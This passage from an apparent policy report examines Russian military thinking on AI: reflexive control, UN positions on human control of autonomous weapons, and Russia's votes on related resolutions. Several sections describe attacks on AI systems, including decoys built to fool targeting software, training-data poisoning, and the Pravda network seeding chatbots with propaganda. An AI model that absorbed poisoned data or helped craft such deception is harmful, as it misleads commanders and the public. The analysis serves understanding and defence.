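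The goal is information superiority, which Puranen and Kukkola identify as a core assumption of Russian writing on AI. In theory, a side that sees more, decides faster and manipulates its opponent can win it before a war or in the war's first phase. That side then gains control of the air, and its ground forces deal with any remaining resistance. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not go this way, and Puranen and Kukkola find that the war has turned Russian attention back to large conventional campaigns, at least for now.

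The theory is also defensive. McDermott quotes Kipp, who in 2014 named two threats at the core of Russian strategic culture: high-technology conventional war, and information operations designed to destabilise the Russian state, its society and its allies.

### Reflexive control

The last aim in the ministry's definition, forcing a state into decisions that suit its opponent, closely resembles an idea Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s while working on decision algorithms at the Defence Ministry computing centre that Kitov had once headed. His colleagues used game theory to look for the choice that guaranteed the best result whatever the enemy did. Lefebvre instead proposed modelling the enemy's reasoning and then influencing it.

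In reflexive control, one side gives the other grounds for a decision, and the other side then reaches, apparently by its own choice, the decision the first side wanted. The deceiver therefore has to know how his opponent thinks. In a 1995 article described by Thomas (2004) in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Colonel S. Leonenko called the target a "filter", meaning the set of ideas and experience that a commander uses to separate useful information from useless. The deceiver looks for the filter's weakest point.

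Leonenko also ranked opponents by how many layers of the other side's thinking they take into account. A general who plans without considering the enemy's reasoning has a degree of zero. If he parks dummy tanks on the wrong flank because he expects the enemy to reinforce wherever tanks appear, he has a degree of one. If he knows that the enemy is also trying to predict him and plans for that, he has a degree of two, and might leave real tanks so badly camouflaged that they look like dummies.

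Thomas gives an example from October 1993, when members of parliament were occupying Moscow's White House in defiance of President Boris Yeltsin. Their leaders were the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, who was a Chechen, and Alexander Rutskoi, a former vice president. The police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts. Two officers then staged a radio conversation about storming the building, in which one kept saying to get "the Chechen" and kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and Rutskoi came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize the Ostankino television centre, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

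Thomas heard this story from an Interior Ministry lieutenant. It illustrates the theory well but doesn't prove that the trick worked, because the two men had been under pressure for days and might have sent the crowd to Ostankino anyway. The same difficulty affects most claims about reflexive control, because the enemy believes he made up his own mind whether the operation succeeded or had no effect.

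Western writers sometimes make the problem worse by applying the term "reflexive control" too widely for it to explain much. Thomas's 2019 list of its uses covers about twenty areas and includes an email that tricked opposition supporters into downloading a virus.

### When the deceived party is software

Leonenko noticed early that computers could make reflexive control either harder or easier. A computer can quickly compare many reports and expose a deception that a tired officer would miss, but it lacks intuition, which can make it easier to fool. He therefore wanted to deceive reconnaissance equipment and weapon guidance systems as well as people. Yugoslav forces did this in Kosovo in 1999, when their decoys fooled NATO's sensors and drew NATO fire.

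Decision-support software adds another target between the sensor and the commander. Suppose a program searches 10,000 sites for command posts by looking for a radio transmitter, several vans and a newly dug position. Of these sites, 100 are command posts, and all of them show all three signs. Each sign also appears by chance at one in ten of the other sites, so about ten of those show all three.

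The enemy then builds 400 decoys, each with an old transmitter, some scrap vans and a trench.

| | Before the decoys | After the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Real command posts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary sites flagged by chance | about 10 | about 10 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged site is real | 91% | 20% |

The program still reports 91 percent confidence because its training data included no decoys. It treats the three signs as independent evidence, although one enemy engineer arranged them all. An experienced officer might ask why so many headquarters had left their transmitters on, but he has less reason to ask if he sees only a list marked "command post, 91 percent". He is then deceived as well and approves the strike.

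AI also changes how staff officers prepare a deception. They can study a particular general's biography, habits and weaknesses to fool him, but to fool software they need a copy of it, or something close. They can then test thousands of decoys on the copy without the enemy noticing. This should worry Russia in particular, because if its military does rely on foreign models such as YOLO, as CSIS expects, Ukrainian engineers can download the same ones. A version retrained on Russian combat video would behave differently, so testing decoys on the original would give only a rough guide to what would fool it.

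An attacker can also target a model long before a battle. The Forge, an Australian military website, distinguishes "poisoning", which corrupts the data used to train a model, from "evasion", which gives a trained model misleading input. The decoys are an evasion attack. A poisoning attack might plant mislabelled images in a training set years earlier, so that the model never learns to recognise a certain vehicle.

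A cruder method is to overload the enemy with information. In 1997 Colonel S. A. Komov listed "overload" among the ways to attack an enemy's thinking, by sending him a mass of messages, many of them contradictory. The Atlantic Council warns of a modern equivalent, in which an attacker floods decision-support systems with noisy data. This can make a commander decide late or badly, but the attacker does not control what he decides. Soviet theorists already made that distinction, calling reflexive control constructive when it led the enemy to a chosen decision and destructive when it paralysed his decision-making. The destructive form is much easier to achieve against software.

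New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) argues that the spread of military and commercial sensors has made deception more difficult. A decoy may now have to look right on video, in infrared and on radar, and give off plausible radio signals. Software that compares all of these would catch many cheap decoys. Its users would then trust it more, so a decoy that passed every check would be very valuable.

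### What Russian authors want AI to do

Russian proposals emphasize disrupting enemy command most. Chatham House found in 2021 that Russia gave priority to AI that could disable an opponent's command and communications, seeing this as a relatively cheap way to counter richer armies that depend on satellites and data links. AI could help jamming units classify signals and identify the most important ones. Experts quoted in the newspaper *Izvestiya* expected the automated Bylina system to make electronic warfare 40 to 50 percent more efficient, though the figure means little unless we know what they measured.

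In a 2017 article that Thomas's 2019 paper summarises, the naval theorist F. Chausov presented reflexive control as a way to disorganise the enemy's cycle of finding, assessing, deciding and striking. His methods included false information, virus attacks on networks and electronic jamming. Russian theorists want AI to speed up the same cycle in their own headquarters.

In 2015, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed a dedicated force that would study opposing commanders and prepare "information packets" to influence their decisions. They had human specialists in mind. A language model could now do some of this work, such as summarising everything a general has published, but the summary would not show whether he still held those views.

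Yury Borisov, a former deputy defence minister, said that AI would help Russia contest the information environment and win cyber wars. Chatham House compares two attacks on Ukraine's power grid to show what automation can add. In December 2015, the Russian attackers needed a human operator for each substation. A year later, malware called CRASHOVERRIDE could find the circuit breaker controls and operate them by itself, although it followed fixed instructions and did not learn.

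A senior adviser to the Russian military proposed filling the information space with large amounts of artificial data and "virtual truth" for propaganda. Other authors emphasise defence. Puranen and Kukkola cite proposals for "control centres" that would use AI to protect and control the national information space, though the same systems could influence people through it. Bendett told World Finance that internal security had always been at the forefront of Russian high technology, and that insulating the population from foreign influence was a key priority.

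### "Mental war"

Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to the defence minister, took the psychological side furthest. In 2021 he told the Russian journal *Arsenal Otechestva* that the United States was waging a "mental war" (*mentalnaya voina*) against Russia. He argued that classical war destroys soldiers and cyberwar destroys infrastructure, while mental war aims to change a society's consciousness and its idea of its own civilisation. In his view, a country can rebuild its army and power stations, but damage to people's beliefs might not appear for a generation, and by then it could be irreversible.

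In 2022 he warned of information technologies that could act as weapons of mass destruction against mental activity. Puranen and Kukkola treat this warning as part of a wider Russian belief that sovereignty extends into the information space. In 2019, he and his co-author Losev had presented AI as both an opportunity and a threat.

"Mental war" is difficult to test. A young Russian who prefers foreign films and distrusts state television could be a victim of mental war or could have made up his own mind, and Ilnitsky offers no clear way to tell the difference. His post made his views more significant than a pundit's, but they were not official doctrine. They do show why some Russians would not regard an agreement on military software as enough, because in his view the most dangerous attack would reach Russians through their phones and schools.

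### From proposals to operations

Russia's official interest in using AI for information and cyber operations is clearer than the results. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett finds that the Russian government publicly places significant emphasis on AI in these operations, but he says only that the military is "potentially" using it there. He also warns that the war in Ukraine exposed a wide gap between what Russia says about its forces and what they can do.

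The documented operations mostly involve propaganda. In 2024 allied governments described a Russian tool that created large numbers of convincing fake online personas and wrote posts suited to each persona's supposed interests. According to CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* (2024), the targets included Poland, Spain, Ukraine and the United States. The tool's use is close to the "virtual truth" the adviser had proposed.

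In spring 2025 the media-rating company NewsGuard reported that a network of Russian propaganda sites called Pravda was influencing popular AI chatbots. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes how the sites publish huge amounts of pro-Russian material, which the chatbots then pass on. A chatbot can repeat a false story because its developers trained it on the story, or because it found the story in a web search. Developers can fairly quickly block the sites from search results, but training data is much harder to clean.

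In June 2025, French officials published a technical report tracing the African Initiative's activities from public diplomacy to covert influence operations. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) draws on that report, but a covert operation can be effective without depending on AI.

Such operations are much easier to document than to prove effective. RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?* accepts that the Wagner Group's campaigns in Africa weakened French influence, but finds it more questionable that Russian operations decided the 2016 American or 2024 Romanian election. AI makes it easier to produce posts in large numbers, but this doesn't ensure that people will read them.

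None of these operations fed false data to a military decision-support system. Pravda comes closest because it influences people through chatbots they trust, but a chatbot that reads the public web is a far easier target than a closed military network. In one of the clearest recent cases of tampering with battlefield software, the victims were Russian soldiers, whose doctored copies of AlpineQuest leaked their positions in early 2025.

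### Why openness looks dangerous

Much of this work has to happen in peacetime. Chatham House notes that new tools make it possible to explore foreign systems, plant viruses and run targeted information campaigns long before any fighting. Planting a virus on the first day of a war may be too late, but one planted in a headquarters network three years earlier could be ready to use.

Openness usually helps arms control, because a state that knows more about its opponent's forces has less reason to fear the worst. But disclosing details of command software could help an attacker. An attacker who knew what data a targeting model was trained on would know which decoys to build, and one with a network diagram would know where to break in. This danger is greatest for nuclear command, and it would arise as soon as inspectors asked to see the software.

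Russia also has grounds to suspect that Americans think the same way. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data behind adversaries' military AI. This is one author's proposal, not American policy, but a Russian officer who reads it would be reluctant to reveal where his training data comes from.

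Reflexive control also gives each side a reason to distrust what the other discloses. General M. D. Ionov's list of ways to influence an enemy includes publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine. Major General N. I. Turko, of the General Staff Academy, called reflexive control a method for arms control negotiations. Western officials who know this literature may wonder whether a Russian declaration about human control is meant to inform them or to slow them down.

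Russians have the same suspicion. Some believe the American missile defence programme of the 1980s was a trick to make the Soviet Union exhaust itself by spending. In 2005 V. Kovalev, who had written on nuclear deterrence with colleagues from the Academy of Military Sciences, complained that even joint Russian-American modelling of deterrence gave excellent opportunities for reflexive control over Russia. Western experts propose this kind of exercise to build trust.

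Vladimir Lepsky, a civilian theorist who edited a Russian journal on reflexive processes, took a different view from Kovalev. He hoped that Russians and Americans could study the subject together and learn to control confrontation between them. Some facts are also safer to share than others. For example, telling an opponent that an officer must approve every strike would not help them build a decoy, although they would have to decide whether to believe it.

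### Russia's proposals at the United Nations

Russian diplomats have spent more than 25 years asking for international rules against the kind of attack that Russian theorists describe. Russia sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on information security in 1998. In 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct, under which states would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or spread "information weapons". Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation submitted a revised version in 2015. Russia also circulated a draft convention in 2011 and an updated concept for one in 2023. The 2011 draft defined information war in almost the same words as the Defence Ministry did that year, so the diplomats and the military at least shared a concept of it.

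If every state kept such a promise, disclosing facts about command software would be less dangerous. Planting a virus in a foreign headquarters in peacetime would clearly break it. The Russian proposals also cover the psychological side of information confrontation. The 2011 code asked states to cooperate against information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. Western governments objected that this could justify censorship, since it might cover ordinary journalism or support for an opposition party. They preferred to apply existing international law and add voluntary norms.

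A technical agreement would probably be easier for both sides, but it would leave out much of what Russia says it fears. In Ilnitsky's view, a treaty that protected military networks but did not restrict foreign media would address only the less important threat.

Russia's conduct has also damaged its case. In July 2015 a UN group of information security experts, including one from Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. The first cyberattack on Ukraine's power companies came that December.

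The proposals could be a cover for Russian operations, or a weaker power's sincere attempt to restrain a stronger one. A government could also want legal limits on its opponents and freedom for itself. Its willingness to accept checks would help distinguish these motives, but the code of conduct was voluntary and had no way to verify compliance.

Such a system would be hard to design. The Atlantic Council points out that as military AI grows more complex, foreign interference becomes harder to tell from ordinary failure. If targeting software began recommending empty fields as targets, its owners might spend weeks looking for the cause and still not know whether anyone had broken the rule.

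## Which human-control norms does Russia accept, and which does it reject?

Russia has asked for international rules on information weapons, but it opposes new rules on weapons that use AI. Its diplomats accept that people are responsible for every use of force, that the existing law of war applies to AI, and that each state should review its own new weapons. They also accept that people should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. They reject a common standard for how closely a person must control an attack. In their view, each government may choose its own form of human control, which can include limits set before launch.

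Most of these statements come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons and decides by consensus. Everyone in these talks appeals to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war and requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets.

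In this debate, "human control" means any arrangement that lets people direct, limit or stop a weapon. Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which requires that a person understand each use of force and be able to judge it in context.

### From the 2022 concept to the 2026 working paper

Russia's Defence Ministry adopted a concept on developing and using weapons with AI in 2022. It probably matters more to Russian officers than anything the diplomats have written, but its text does not appear to be public. Russia's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General mentions the concept directly after a passage on training troops in IHL, but describes none of its contents. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), writes that the concept contains internal guidelines on human accountability, but he quotes none of them. Outsiders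 therefore can't tell whether the ministry holds its officers to a stricter or looser standard than Russia's diplomats offer abroad.

The concept's scope is also unclear. In August 2022 Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the ministry's AI directorate, said that AI was "present in all weapons", especially high-precision ones, according to TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022). If the term "AI" is used as loosely in the concept, the concept covers most of Russia's modern arsenal. Burenok had complained about such loose usage a year earlier.

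Russia (2018) wanted the GGE to separate existing, highly automated weapons from future autonomous ones with "advanced" AI, and to discuss only what the future ones might be. In a March 2019 paper circulated by the United Nations (2019), it argued that highly automated systems could reduce harm from operators' mistakes. It suggested using them to destroy military targets, guard nuclear power stations, dams and bridges, and eliminate terrorist groups. In 2021 Russia told the GGE that IHL did not need to be "modernized or adapted" for such weapons. Its next major statement was a March 2024 GGE paper, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as a presentation of Russia's "approaches" to autonomous weapons. Mako treats that paper as the basis of Russia's current position.

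Russia has since made submissions to the Secretary-General in 2024 and 2025 and issued a working paper in June 2026. Much of the wording is the same, but some of the changes are important.

Russia has written about a broader subject each year. In 2024 it was lethal autonomous weapons, in 2025 all weapons and military equipment with AI, and in 2026 military AI in general, including data analysis, logistics and maintenance. In 2026 Russia also listed "AI systems that directly support combat operations" as a possible topic for international discussion. Svod and the targeting software now in combat trials would fit under that topic, but not under lethal autonomous weapons, because they are not weapons.

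Russia's language about switching weapons off has become weaker. In 2024 and 2025 it wrote that the control system of such a weapon should let a human operator, or a higher-level control system, intervene and deactivate it. That wording already had a gap, because the higher-level system could itself be software. The 2026 paper drops the requirement and lists intervention and deactivation only as two "possible methods" of control. The diplomats may have just shortened the passage, since most of the paper concerns future UN talks, although keeping the requirement would have taken only one sentence.

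The list of concepts Russia rejects has grown. In 2024 it objected to "meaningful human control" and to discussing the form and degree of human involvement. In 2025 it added predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability to the list. Its view of human rights law also hardened. In its first two submissions, Russia treated human rights as an insufficient reason to restrict a weapon, but in its 2026 paper it described bringing human rights law into the talks at all as counterproductive.

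In 2026, however, Russia wrote that states need a unified and clear understanding of how existing law applies to military AI in practice, and called this a "necessary precondition" for meeting their obligations. This fits poorly with its long-standing claim that existing law is enough. If states don't yet agree on what the law requires of an officer using AI, their armies can all comply in good faith and still follow different rules.

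### The norms one by one

The table gives Russia's position in its own words. The years refer to the two submissions and the 2026 working paper.

| Norm | Russia's position | Its wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are responsible for the use of force | Accepts | Responsibility rests with "the official who assigns a mission for them and orders their use" | 2024, 2025 |
| IHL applies to weapons with AI | Accepts | "fully applicable" | 2024, 2025 |
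| States review new weapons for legality | Accepts, with no common procedure | Reviews are "well regulated by the States at national level" | 2024 |
| People can intervene and deactivate | Accepts, in weaker terms since 2026 | "timely intervention and deactivation" | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| A person directly controls each attack | Accepts no such duty | Control is possible "by means other than direct control" | 2024, 2025 |
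| Common standard of meaningful human control | Rejects | Such categories "have no general relation to law" | 2024, 2025 |
| "Responsible application" of AI | Rejects | "subjective in nature" | 2026 |
| Explainability and traceability as criteria | Rejects | "subjective, non-legal in nature" | 2026 |
| Human rights law as a basis for limits | Rejects | "counterproductive" | 2026 |
| New binding restrictions | Rejects | No "convincing reasons" in 2025; "premature" in 2026 | 2025, 2026 |

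The national weapon review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The article does not prescribe a method or oblige a state to publish the result. Russia wants to keep it that way, although it would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether a Russian review has ever stopped a weapon. AI makes the review less reliable, because engineers can retrain a drone's neural network after lawyers have approved it, and the drone may then choose different targets.

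Russia associates the phrase "responsible application" with Western states, and reasonably asks who decides whether a government's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. It suspects that leading countries would write standards that suit themselves and hold others back. But Russia's alternative, national discretion, has a similar problem, because each government judges its own conduct.

Russia's rejection of explainability and traceability is harder to defend. IHL treaties require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, although they don't use either term. An officer can hardly verify a target if the software shows him a ranked list and no reasons. Traceability would also help to establish the personal responsibility that Russia accepts, for example through a log of what the program displayed and who approved the strike. Without such a log, a court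 might know which officer gave the order but not what the program had shown him.

The objection to "reliability" is even stranger, because Russia's own list of control methods starts with reliability. Russia seems to accept it as an aim for engineers and object to it only as an international criterion. That distinction would also explain why Russian diplomats reject explainability abroad while Zatsarinny and Ivanov want Russian certification to ensure it.

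Russia's arguments on new rules leave very little to regulate, because they exclude almost every weapon, existing or future. Russia holds that existing highly automated weapons should not form a special category, because automation makes them accurate enough to comply with the law. It also holds that future weapons are too poorly defined for states to discuss restrictions. Definitions are a real difficulty, though. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of Shakirov's study, the lack of a common language complicates discussion within countries as well as between them.

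Russia has accepted shared conclusions when they restate existing law. In 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed by consensus that nobody may use autonomous weapons if they cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, a rule that already applied to every other weapon. Richard Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, called the group's report disappointing. In November 2024, however, Russia voted against a draft resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024).

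### Control that need not be direct

Russia mainly argues that a person can control a weapon without supervising it. The 2024 and 2025 submissions list eight methods of control, and the 2026 paper repeats them with small changes. Some methods concern the machine and the people around it, such as making it reliable, testing it in realistic conditions, checking its production and disposal, and allowing only trained people to operate it. Others limit the mission by type of target, duration, area and scale. Only intervention and deactivation require a person to be able to act while the weapon is working.

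The idea behind this is sensible. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the law judges the officer who fired it by what he knew at the time. He can better predict the effects of a weapon that can search only a small area for a short time. In 2025 Russia wrote that control relies on all the information available "at the moment this decision is made". On this view, what happens afterward seems to matter much less.

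Language may also help explain why the list is so broad. The Russian word *kontrol* usually means checking or supervision, while steering and directing are *upravlenie*. Inspecting a factory is therefore a natural example of *kontrol*, though it seems odd as an example of human control in English.

Russia says control "can" be exercised by these means but does not specify how many of them a weapon needs. A government could train its operators, inspect the factory, set no limit on the search area and still claim human control. Reliability is a particularly weak substitute for human control, because a perfectly reliable weapon will carry out its instructions even after events have made them wrong.

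For comparison, Begishev (2026), in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*, gives a definition of meaningful human control that is precise enough to apply. Ildar Begishev works at Kazan Innovative University in Russia and has drafted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. His definition has four conditions:

- People have enough information about the system and its surroundings, and understand both.
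- They keep the ability to make informed decisions about force, including stopping the weapon in time.
- They are responsible for decisions to use lethal force.
- They can actively monitor the system throughout its use.

Begishev also exempts systems that operate for a limited time in a limited area, but only if an operator supervises them continuously and can stop them. Russia's diplomats, by contrast, treat limits on time and area as a possible alternative to supervision.

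### One loitering munition

To illustrate the difference, suppose an artillery unit sends a loitering munition to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for self-propelled howitzers, with a time limit of 30 minutes. Ten minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the radio link, and the munition continues searching on its own.

| Russian method of control | What it means for this munition | Does it help after the link fails? |
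|---|---|---|
| Reliability and fault tolerance | It dives into an empty field if a sensor breaks | Yes |
| Limits on targets | It attacks only what its software classifies as a howitzer | Yes, if the software is right |
| Limits on time, area and scale | 30 minutes, 20 square kilometres, one warhead | Yes |
| Intervention and deactivation | The operator can cancel the attack by radio | No |
| Realistic testing | Engineers have tried the software over similar farmland | Only if conditions match the tests |
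| Trained personnel | The operator knows what the software tends to confuse | No, his work is over |
| Checks on production and disposal | Inspectors have tested the fuse | Yes, against faulty parts |

Suppose the howitzers have driven away. Sixty civilian tractors, trucks and cars remain in the area, and the software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in a hundred as a howitzer. If the munition scans each vehicle once and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent.

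Halving the area, and with it the number of vehicles, reduces the chance to about 26 percent, so limits of the kind Russia lists do protect civilians. If the link still worked and an operator who had to confirm each target caught nine out of ten mistakes, the chance would fall to about 6 percent even over the full area. The operator can also notice that the howitzers have gone, a change that preset limits cannot account for.

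Under Begishev's definition, the munition would have to stop when the link failed, because nobody could monitor it or intervene. The 2026 version of Russia's list would permit the remaining 20 minutes of searching. The 2024 and 2025 wording is harder to apply. A strict reader could argue that a munition nobody can reach fails the requirement for intervention, while a lenient one could answer that its designers did provide a radio link, which the enemy jammed.

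An officer in Ukraine would object that jamming is routine, so a munition that aborts its attack whenever it loses contact would often be useless. As a compromise, the operator could select a particular howitzer on his screen, and the software could then guide the munition through the final seconds even without a link. Many supporters of meaningful human control could probably accept this, because a person would have judged that target in context. It also resembles the target lock-on that Belousov described in June 2026.

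Russia might not count the searching munition as an autonomous weapon. Its 2024 definition covers only a fully autonomous, unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement by an operator. A loitering munition is arguably ordnance because it destroys itself as it strikes, and choosing its search area could count as operator involvement. A weapon could therefore select its own target and still fall outside a treaty that used this definition. The 2025 submission avoids the problem by discussing all weapons with AI, but it offers no new definition.

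### Where diplomats and theorists part

The diplomats and the military theorists agree most closely on responsibility. The diplomats want an official to answer for the mission he assigns. This is very close to one-man command, under which a commander answers for his unit however he gave the order. The 2025 submission also requires the official to know how the system works and to decide whether and how to use it. To reduce risk, Russia suggests, among other measures, giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions, which is also the job cautious theorists want AI to do.

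In 2024 and 2025, Russia's diplomats listed an operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that AI could reduce, along with his errors and his mental or physical state. They may have had hatred or fanaticism in mind, but the phrase would also cover a soldier who refuses to fire on a family. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue nearly the opposite in the Russian journal *Armament and Economics*, saying that AI cannot replace human intellect because it has a moral and spiritual side that governs how people behave.

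The theorists are also less confident about the law. Burenok saw legal compliance as a set of unsolved problems, while the diplomats present it as one of AI's advantages. His idea of real AI, which can reprogram itself, also complicates the official list. Nobody can test in advance how a program that has not been written yet will behave, so testing would provide less control over a weapon the closer it came to his ideal.

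Kovalev also asks for more than the diplomats do. He wants operators to be able to interpret and correct a system's results, which requires something close to the explainability that Russia rejects as a criterion. Kozyulin, who heads a research centre at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, warns that autonomous weapons and military AI create new threats that people need to identify in time. The 2026 paper accepts discussion of risks but maintains that the existing means of human control can effectively reduce them.

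Russia's official position is compatible with both schools of theorists. It allows commanders to keep an officer in charge of every strike, or to let an AI system find and attack targets if they set limits beforehand and accept responsibility. Because the position leaves the form of control to each state, Russia could adopt the second approach without changing its diplomatic policy. There is no sign that Russian diplomats wrote the texts for this purpose, and Puranen and Kukkola caution that debates in Russian military journals do not fully match how the ministry prepares for war.

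### A Russian draft of a ban

Begishev's draft convention, published in April 2026, contains much of what Russia refuses to accept. It would ban the development, production, acquisition, transfer and use of any weapon that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. He bases the ban partly on human rights law, human dignity and the "dictates of the public conscience", which Russia's diplomats do not accept as sufficient reasons to prohibit a weapon.

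The draft is also unusually demanding. A state would have 30 days after joining to declare its autonomous weapons, including any development programmes, and 120 days to present a plan for destroying or modifying them. It would have to finish all of this work within eight months of the treaty's entry into force. A new international organisation with a 41-member executive board would carry out scheduled inspections, and any member state could demand an inspection of another. States would also report every year on military AI and on automated weapons that the treaty permits.

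Some of the drafting needs more work. Begishev defines an autonomous weapon as one without meaningful human control, so the exemption for missile and air defences under such control is redundant. The eight-month deadline is probably unrealistic for software that an army has installed in thousands of drones. A state could also remove a prohibited targeting mode before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

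This is one academic's proposal. It commits nobody and gives no reason to expect a change in Moscow's position. But it shows that a scholar at a Russian university can argue in print for a ban with intrusive inspections during wartime. In the introduction, Begishev notes the legal questions raised by autonomous weapons in Ukraine but doesn't criticise any government. Russian officers often take the same care when they want to disagree in print.

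Begishev's draft would not address the use of small drones to hunt civilians, one of the worst practices in the war. A person who flies such a drone by video link sees the target, understands the situation, can turn away and bears responsibility for the strike, so the drone meets all four of his conditions.

### Does AI spare civilians in Ukraine?

Russia has argued since 2019 that automation can make attacks more accurate and reduce unintended strikes on civilians. In 2026 it added that AI helps armies distinguish targets, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. The reasoning is plausible for accidents, since software does not get tired and guidance that works through jamming can stop a drone from falling on the wrong house. Russia gives no figures for these claims in the two submissions or the working paper.

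Russia's record in the war looks very different from its November 2024 description of itself as "fully committed to IHL norms and principles" (Russia 2024). According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Mako also cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations that describe widespread and systematic attacks, including deliberate ones meant to spread terror and drive people from their homes, and says this conduct may amount to crimes against humanity.

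Mako concludes from this record that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with IHL than to strengthen it. The casualty figures don't establish this, because they cover all short-range drones without separating those that used AI from the rest, or one side's strikes from the other's. People normally fly these drones themselves, and the rise in casualties could come simply from both armies using many more of them.

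Mako's best example is drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot break the connection, so the operator sees live video and can call off the attack until the last moment. He has more control than almost any other drone pilot in the war. Yet Russian forces have used these drones to chase civilians, a practice people call a "human safari".

The harm done by piloted drones is therefore evidence about human control more than about AI. Keeping an operator in the loop does not protect civilians when he or his commander wants to attack them. Better software might even make matters worse by helping him hit the people he has chosen. Greater accuracy can reduce accidents, but a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful however accurate it is.

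This weakens the case for meaningful human control as sufficient protection. Such control is still useful against mistakes like the one the loitering munition makes over the farmland, and it leaves a person whom a court could hold responsible. The evidence weakens Russia's position more, because that position relies on states to apply existing law in good faith and choose their own methods of control. The law already forbids attacks on civilians. Operators had the technical means to obey it, but the national system that Russia describes as adequate did not stop them from breaking it.

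A proper test of Russia's claim would compare similar strikes with and without AI and count the civilians harmed per military target hit. The Defence Ministry may already have much of the data in its database of drone strikes. Independent reviewers would have to check how casualties were classified, because an operator who kills a civilian has a strong incentive to record the victim as a soldier.

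## What has Russia done in negotiations on military AI, and why?

Russia has voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons, on military AI and on AI in nuclear command. In November 2026 it used the consensus rule in Geneva to stop states from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States did not want a treaty either and helped weaken the text. Russia objected to new rules before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but since the invasion its diplomats have also been willing to hold up whole meetings over procedure.

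### The votes in New York

Russia has no veto in the General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by majority vote, and these resolutions do not bind states. The First Committee votes on drafts about weapons before the full Assembly does. The vote counts below come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and a short online notice, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

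| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Military AI | First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |

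Russia also opposed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported in 2023. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

In December 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no, but other states had reservations and abstained, including China, India and Israel. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, which are either fighting Russia or share a border with it, also abstained, perhaps because they were reluctant to limit weapons they might need against it.

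The 2024 resolution also set up talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). This probably added to Russia's dislike of the resolution, since any shift from Geneva to New York weakens Russia's veto.

In 2025 the United States, which had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in opposing the resolutions on military AI and nuclear command. Russia may have voted against discussing the risks of AI in nuclear command simply because, as a nuclear power, it does not want the Assembly to discuss its command system, whatever it plans to do with AI. The American vote makes this explanation more likely. Russia's vote therefore may not conflict with its generals' assurances that people will keep control of the missiles.

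The resolution on military AI was mild. According to a United Nations transcript, the diplomat who introduced it for the Netherlands said that its sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and that the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Russia may have opposed the resolution more because the Netherlands sponsored it than because of what it said. The Netherlands had also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary declarations, and it did not invite Russia to the first one, in The Hague in February 2023. Russia has since rejected the idea of "responsible application" as subjective. It could easily have seen the Dutch resolution as an attempt to bring the results of a Western summit into the UN.

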